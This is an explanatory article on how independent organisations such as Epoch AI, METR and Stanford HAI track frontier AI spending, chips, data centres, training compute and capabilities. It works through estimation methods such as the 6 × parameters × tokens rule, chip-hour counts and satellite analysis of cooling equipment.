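# Independent monitoring of frontier AI compute and capability trends

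## What do independent AI trackers measure, and who runs them?

An independent AI tracker is an organisation outside government that regularly publishes measurements or estimates of AI's inputs (money, specialised chips and the computing power they supply) and outputs (models and the tasks they can do). Trackers focus mostly on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which build the most advanced models, known as frontier models. These developers publish only part of what they know about their spending, hardware and training methods, and trackers try to work out the rest.

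### From money to capabilities

Trackers can measure something at each step from inputs to outputs, starting with money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, the publications page of the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Sellers record this kind of spending as revenue. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, took in $11.3 billion from computing products in its 2023 fiscal year and $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip types to estimate how many chips the company sold.

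An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large volume of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000, and an AI chip at full load draws roughly as much electricity as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. The computing power these chips provide is usually called compute. The word can mean either the total capacity of the chips that a company or country has, or the number of operations used for one task.

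Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, trackers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

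The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Running a finished model for users (inference) also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through many steps using software tools) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to how much arithmetic a company can do than to how many users it can serve.

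Trackers estimate the electrical power, computing capacity and construction dates of data centres, where thousands of chips run together. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures from November 2026. Trackers need to count ownership and use separately, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge fleets and give only part of them to their frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

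Some of that capacity goes into training runs, in which computers fit a model to data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. One H100 chip, running at its rated 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need more than 600 years to do this. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could have done more than 20 such runs in a month. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that lawmakers have since used.

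Models can be hard to count because developers release variants of them. Epoch AI counts the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as one model in its list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Its main database covers more than 3,700 models, with their size, training data, hardware and cost where someone has disclosed or estimated them.

Trackers also measure capability, or what the models can do. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and by January 2026 models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 that Epoch AI had not made public. Once the leading models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, encountered this problem in 2026 with its measure of a model's time horizon,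 the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and by May METR was warning readers that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. To address saturation, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

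The links do not grow at the same speed. The figures below are Epoch AI's.

| Link | Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year |
| Chips | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| Chips | Performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Training runs | Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times a year since 2020 |
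| Capabilities | Highest ECI score | 14 points a year since September 2024 |

Training compute has grown faster than the chip supply partly because developers have used more chips for each run and run them for longer. If both kept growing at these rates, single runs would take up a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Capability also has to be measured separately, because a fivefold rise in training FLOP does not correspond to a fixed gain in ECI points. Trackers therefore measure chip supply, training compute and capability, rather than compute alone.

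### The organisations

Epoch AI covers more of the chain than any other public source. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, and by 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and a budget of $5 million, according to its annual review (Epoch AI, 2026). It publishes short analyses about once a week and maintains databases of models, benchmarks, chips, data centres and companies, which anyone may download and reuse with credit. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) says the chip file is updated daily. The estimates in it, however, change only when new evidence arrives, mostly with companies' quarterly results.

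METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which was part of the Alignment Research Center until late 2023, measures AI capabilities. Besides time horizons, it publishes evaluations of individual models, reviews of developers' own risk reports and, more recently, investigations of incidents. Its main series appears on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which offers the raw data and analysis code for free. METR updates the page irregularly. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the staff skip some releases and tell readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. A model's absence may therefore reflect METR's workload rather than anything about the model. In May 2026, the page had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

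Universities publish their tracking annually. The best-known example is the AI Index, a free report of about 400 pages from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which has tracked research, technical performance, investment, policy and public opinion since 2017. Much of its data comes from other organizations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figures on notable models from Epoch AI, so finding the same trend in both sources is not independent confirmation. The report also cautions that Epoch's staff pick those models by hand, so the collection is not a census.

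The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Its team scores each company out of 100 on matters such as training data, compute and monitoring after release, and publishes the results openly about once a year. The index doesn't estimate any company's compute, but other trackers can use it to see where missing disclosures will force them to rely on estimates.

Commercial firms sell much of what they know. SemiAnalysis, which Dylan Patel founded in 2020, publishes a newsletter with more than 284,000 monthly readers but sells its detailed data separately to institutions. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* is a quarterly workbook that covers chip shipments, prices, memory and each large customer's installed chips, with forecasts to 2030. The workbook appears more detailed than the free databases, but people who have not paid for it cannot check it, so it matters more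 to investors than to public debate.

Three other firms focus on finished models. Artificial Analysis compares models' benchmark scores, speed and price on a free website that it updates as new models appear, and sells deeper analysis. Arena, which began as the academic project Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better and turns the votes into a free, continually updated ranking. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how easily attackers can make AI systems break their rules, publishes some of the results and sells testing and protection.

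### Why anyone wants numbers from outside

AI developers publish their own figures in technical reports, financial filings and the "system cards" that accompany new models. These figures draw on information that no outsider has. But the companies compete, so each has good commercial reasons to keep its training methods secret and to announce the results that make its product look good. The main problem is that the figures are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests and units and may change them the next year.

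Disclosure has also been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added indicators in 2025 and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But individual cases also suggest a decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers took the matter up. Training compute is among the topics on which the whole industry is most opaque. Companies do tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but they describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to judge the results.

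In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to businesses earned on average about five times as many points for transparency about their models' inputs as the nine that serve consumers, wholly or in part. So the products the public uses most come largely from the developers that disclose the least about what went into them.

Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, are the other possible source. A government can demand information where the law gives it the power, and a company may show officials things it would show nobody else, but officials often cannot publish what they learn this way. Trackers cannot compel anyone to share information, but they are free to publish whatever they can work out. In practice the two overlap, because governments hire trackers. Epoch AI has advised Britain's science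 and technology department, and METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, says in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, and everyone else gets a limited and delayed view.

### Three senses of "independent"

Nearly all these organisations describe themselves as independent, but they mean different things by it. Epoch AI's *Funders* calls the organisation an independent nonprofit and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among its past clients. Stanford HAI describes the AI Index as an independent initiative, and its steering committee includes experts from industry. METR calls its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 independent, although it ran the test before release and in partnership with the model's developer. None of these descriptions is false,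 because independence can concern money, data or permission to publish.

A tracker is financially independent if the companies it measures do not pay it. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Epoch AI is funded mainly by grants and also takes paid commissions from developers, on condition that it keeps full editorial control over anything it publishes. SemiAnalysis's customers include chip companies and large cloud providers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues, however, that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in older and larger industries.

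A tracker's data is independent if the tracker could produce its number without the company's cooperation. Estimates based on satellite photographs and building permits for a data centre come close to this, while those based on a company's own disclosures depend on the company. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years in terms of electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted those figures into H100-equivalents by its own method and without OpenAI's input, but any error in the original figures would carry over into the estimate. For capabilities, independence depends on whether the tracker can access the model without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's evaluation reports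 by the developer's role. Of 15 reports between March 2023 and September 2026, METR marked 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. All three concern models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Independence of approval means that the company being tracked cannot stop or alter publication. A tracker that uses only public material has this automatically, but one that wants to see unreleased models or internal records has to negotiate. Sevilla said Epoch AI was hesitant to test models before release partly because it feared confidentiality agreements. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for review and approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and private information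 without the right to approve the public report. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information. Until a company had approved the use of that information, it could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public.

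## How can an outsider estimate the compute used to train a model?

A few developers report how much compute they used to train a model. For other models, outsiders can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the developer has disclosed too little for either calculation, outsiders have to infer a figure from the model's cost, its test scores or its similarity to other models. Epoch AI explains in *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills its model database, that it prefers to count operations because a calculation from hardware usually involves a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

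### Counting operations

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of these models, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, so together they add four more. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens are counted again for each pass.

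Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test case because Meta published the inputs for both main methods. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The team gives the same total in its paper, although it may well have used the same rule to get it.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the same passage. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens in its instructions for measuring chip performance on this model. That is about 9% more per token than the rule gives, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The error grows with passage length, but at this length it is small compared with the other errors in outsiders' estimates.

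Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them, so the formula should include only the active parameters, those used for a given token. If a model has 400 billion parameters and 40 billion are active, training it takes about a tenth of the operations needed for a dense model of the same size on the same data. An outsider who knows only the total size could therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

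Token counts can also be incomplete, because developers often train in several stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says that Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on 950 billion tokens in "midtraining", in addition to the main pretraining run.

### Counting chip-hours

An outsider who knows about the hardware can use a different formula:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

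Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs, but usually has to assume a value. When it analysed what drove the growth of training compute, only 22 of the models in its sample had utilisation estimates.

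For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, as reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, which would get through that many hours in about 78 days. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have done:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

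The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from operation counting is about 35% of this. If Meta had published only the chip-hours, an outsider assuming 30–50% utilisation would have estimated 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the right answer.

The Llama Team reports a higher utilisation, of 38–43%. Part of the gap probably comes from attention operations, which the usual definition of utilisation includes. With Nvidia's operation count, the implied figure rises from 35% to about 38%. Lost time could explain the rest, because Meta's percentages measure training speed while the job was running, whereas the model card's total appears to include all the chip time the job took. The team lists more than 400 interruptions, 148 of them caused by faulty chips. If stoppages took up about 8% of the hours, they would explain the remaining difference between 38% and the 41% that Meta reports for its main 16,384-chip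 configuration.

Misreading the inputs can change the estimate more than any of these corrections. The same model card's total of 39.3 million hours covers all three Llama 3.1 models, so using it for the largest one would make the estimate 27% too high. The H100's peak speed is also twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, so guessing the wrong number format may put the estimate off by a factor of two.

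### When the developer discloses neither

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the inputs for either calculation. Sometimes an executive mentions what a model cost, and outsiders can divide this by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip-hours. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, using prices from the cloud company Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which it used to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

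The range is wide partly because the conversion from spending to compute is uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied Chinese developers and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a pretraining utilisation of 15–35%. Across those ranges, the compute that a given budget buys could vary almost fivefold.

The price and speed of the finished model are weaker clues. A model with more active parameters needs more computation to generate each token, so a slow and expensive model is probably a large one. But price also depends on the company's profit margin, and speed also depends on its chips and how many users share them. Neither indicates how many tokens the company used in training.

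An outsider can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating scores to compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on models with known compute that it had left out of the curve-fitting. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, while the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

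Estimating compute from benchmark scores only works if the models being compared get similar results from the same amount of compute. Training methods become more efficient over time, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used for a newer one. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. It also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation at that stage raises their scores. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, benchmark scores have become much less useful for estimating training compute. Anyone studying how capability depends on compute also has to leave these estimates out, as Epoch AI advises, because the estimates were calculated from benchmark scores and using them would risk circularity.

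If even benchmark scores don't help, an outsider can only compare the model with others. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 took 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train by starting from a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assuming that Anthropic had scaled up from there. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure was itself an estimate from benchmark scores. Epoch AI gave no number for GPT-4.1, o1 and six other models, but listed them among models above 10^25 FLOP because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

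### How large the errors can be

xAI has not published the total compute used to train Grok 4, an important model it released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a separate analysis, it estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague" and the uncertainty as significant, but gives no range for either estimate. It derived its estimates of Grok 4's cost ($490 million) and electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) from the same chip-hours, so they can't be used to check the chip-hours figure.

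The FLOP and GPU-hour estimates do not match well. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation, which is above the range that Epoch AI considers typical. At 30–50% utilisation, the same hours would give 2.6–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI may have done some of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

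Epoch AI uses three labels for uncertainty in its main database, each representing a 90% confidence interval. The last column below shows the range each label implies for a central estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | Range around 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Reported figures, or one minor assumption such as utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 |
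| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Several unclear details | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |

Even a compute estimate labeled "Confident" can be three times too high or too low. The label covers a model's parameters and training data as well as its compute, and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure may be more accurate than the label suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, some charts mark Speculative models with question marks, a warning that readers miss if they see only a headline number.

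### What counts as training compute

Even someone with complete access to a company's records would have to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that there is no standard method. They recommend counting only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Their reasons are that research on how performance grows with compute is based on pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1%, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training (everything done to refine the model afterwards), but not the generation of synthetic data.

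Estimates of training compute can no longer ignore post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Even a company's own figures now need to specify whether they include post-training. When Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic had to clarify that this included reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in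 *backslashN's Shortform*.

Reinforcement learning also makes both main methods less reliable. The model generates its own practice answers, so descriptions of the training data do not include the number of tokens involved. Generating text also uses only a small share of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and outsiders have little idea how small. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. Applying a pretraining figure of 40% to reinforcement learning chip-hours would overestimate the compute several times over.

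Compute used for reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than the same amount used for additional pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many tasks. Two models trained with the same total compute may therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

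Developing a model can depend on compute used to train or run other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the usual count includes only the student's training. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, with the much larger Behemoth as the teacher. Developers also use existing models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, according to Epoch AI. Including the teacher's own training would give a fuller account of what a small model required, but it would count the same operations again for every student.

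The largest omission is the work that never becomes part of a released model, such as experiments, failed runs and abandoned models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may be higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Even so, final training runs account for only a small part of what a company spends on developing models.

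### How solid is the growth trend?

Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable.

Many of the compute figures behind such trends are guesses. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It considered nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had developed 19 of the models, and none of those had a high-precision estimate. The largest estimate, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, was labeled high-precision, although it relied partly on statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Another 22 models might have belonged on the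 list, but there was too little information to decide.

The growth rate is still more reliable than most of the individual figures, because it spreads their errors over a long period and a roughly 10,000-fold increase. If the earliest estimates were right but all the recent ones were three times too high, true growth over six years would be about 4.2 times a year instead of five. If the recent estimates were ten times too high, it would be about 3.4. Random errors partly cancel out, so a bias that affects all the recent estimates in the same direction is a more serious danger.

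The choice of models matters about as much. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest models of any kind had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. This figure excluded two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which had used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3. Epoch also checked the trend by extending it from GPT-3, released in 2020. At four to five times a year, the largest model would have used 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch had estimated its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is encouraging, but the GPT-4 figure is itself an estimate based on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time.

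## How can an outsider count AI chips and data centres?

An outsider can work bottom-up, by estimating how many chips each data centre holds and adding up the sites, or top-down, by starting from the number of chips that manufacturers sold. Epoch AI does both, and the sites it tracks account for less than half of the compute it estimates from chip sales.

### Finding a site and measuring its power

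Large data centres are hard to hide because they cover a lot of land, need permits and attract local news coverage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives an example of how to find them. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

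From above, a data centre resembles a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation, which rarely appear together anywhere else. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

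Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good indication of a site's power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One building at Google's Omaha data centre has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for the building. Calculating the capacity from the water flow in a permit document gives about 212 MW.

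The method is usually less exact than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers had tuned it on the same data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause larger errors. When they treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

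Air-quality permits provide a check on estimates of a site's power. Operators normally need one for their backup diesel generators, and the documents give the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest sites increasingly have less. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

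Other researchers could repeat the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### From watts to chips

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases its power estimates on regulatory filings and outside reporting, and uses satellite images to determine which buildings are finished. It gives 398 MW of IT power for the first seven buildings, 626 MW for 11 and 910 MW for 16, or about 57 MW per building.

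In this case Amazon had identified the chip. The head of its cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a Trainium2 at about 871 watts, including its share of the servers and other IT equipment, and at 0.656 H100-equivalents. For the 16 buildings that Epoch AI counted as operating by March 2026, this gives:

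910 MW ÷ 871 W ≈ 1.045 million chips

1.045 million × 0.656 ≈ 686,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI adds 20% for cooling and other overheads at sites run by the largest cloud companies, which brings the whole facility's power to about 1.1 GW. That is 1.6 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent, or 1.3 kW counting only IT power. Two sources can therefore give different power figures for the same site and both be right, if one includes overheads and the other doesn't.

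The ratio also depends on the chip, because newer designs do more arithmetic per watt. An H100 accounts for about 1.45 kW of IT power. Nvidia's later GB200 accounts for 2.09 kW but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it needs only 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent. If New Carlisle held GB200s, the same 910 MW would support 1.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 686,000. When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner was buying, usually allowing three months between sale and installation.

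In October 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for New Carlisle to 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 MW. The increase comes from two more buildings, which it assumed had opened because their roofs had been finished for long enough. Its latest high-resolution image, from June, showed equipment around them still under construction. The additional compute needs less than 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the same ratio Epoch AI projects for future buildings with Trainium3 chips, so it seems to have assumed newer chips in these two buildings too.

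### Counting from the factory

Top-down estimates don't require finding every building. You et al. use comments from Nvidia's earnings reports to split its revenue among chip types, then divide each part by an estimated average price. If the assumed price is 10% too low, the chip count is 11% too high. For Google's TPUs, they estimate what Google pays Broadcom, the company that produces the chips, and derive a price per chip from production costs.

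The supply of components limits how many AI chips anyone can make. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, advanced silicon wafers made mostly by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a TSMC process called CoWoS that packages memory and processor together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its supply-chain data estimates the supply of each component and compares it with what the estimated chip sales would have required. If those sales would have required more packaging than the industry could provide, the sales estimate must be too high. The comparison can't reveal an underestimate, because spare components might have gone into other products.

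Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that its annual component estimates agree with those of several outside analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce. The agreement is reassuring, although analysts who read the same company reports could make the same errors.

Trade records show where AI chips went. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

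### Why the two totals differ

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but many were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer.

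Epoch AI's bottom-up count in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 sites, with about 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of deployed compute. The 12 million probably includes capacity still under construction, because if it were all running, a 27% share would imply a world total of about 44 million, more than twice what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

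By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, with estimated coverage of 44%, and on 3 December the estimate was 46%. Much of the compute missing in July was probably in data centres that Epoch AI had not yet found or analysed, because new construction alone could hardly have raised coverage so fast.

Much of the remaining gap is probably sites below 100 MW, which are each obscure but could add up to a lot of compute. The database also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and its coverage is less complete outside the United States, where permits can be harder to find. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

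Part of the gap may come from errors in either total. The 90% interval for the December figure runs from 30% to 79%. The totals are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI uses its chip-ownership data to infer what a site contains, and its site data to estimate what Amazon and SpaceXAI own. To avoid circular reasoning, it relies only on ownership figures that do not come from its site data. Comparing the totals is still useful because a large mismatch shows where to look for missing sources. Climate scientists similarly compare separate estimates of emissions and absorption in a carbon budget.

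### What company accounts add

An outsider who knows what a company spends on renting chips can estimate how many it uses:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending ÷ (price per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. It estimated a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year from press reports and assumed that each H100-equivalent cost $1.95 per hour. This gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

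Outsiders can test the method on OpenAI, because it has also disclosed its electrical power. For the end of 2025, the estimate is 1.64 million H100-equivalents based on spending and 1.74 million based on power. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 506,000, almost a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates, since a year's total spending does not show how much compute the company was using in December.

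Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, covers spending through the third quarter of 2026 and finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, more slowly than Anthropic's. Before this analysis, Epoch AI had to piece together Anthropic's 2025 expenses from The Information's reporting on the company's internal projections.

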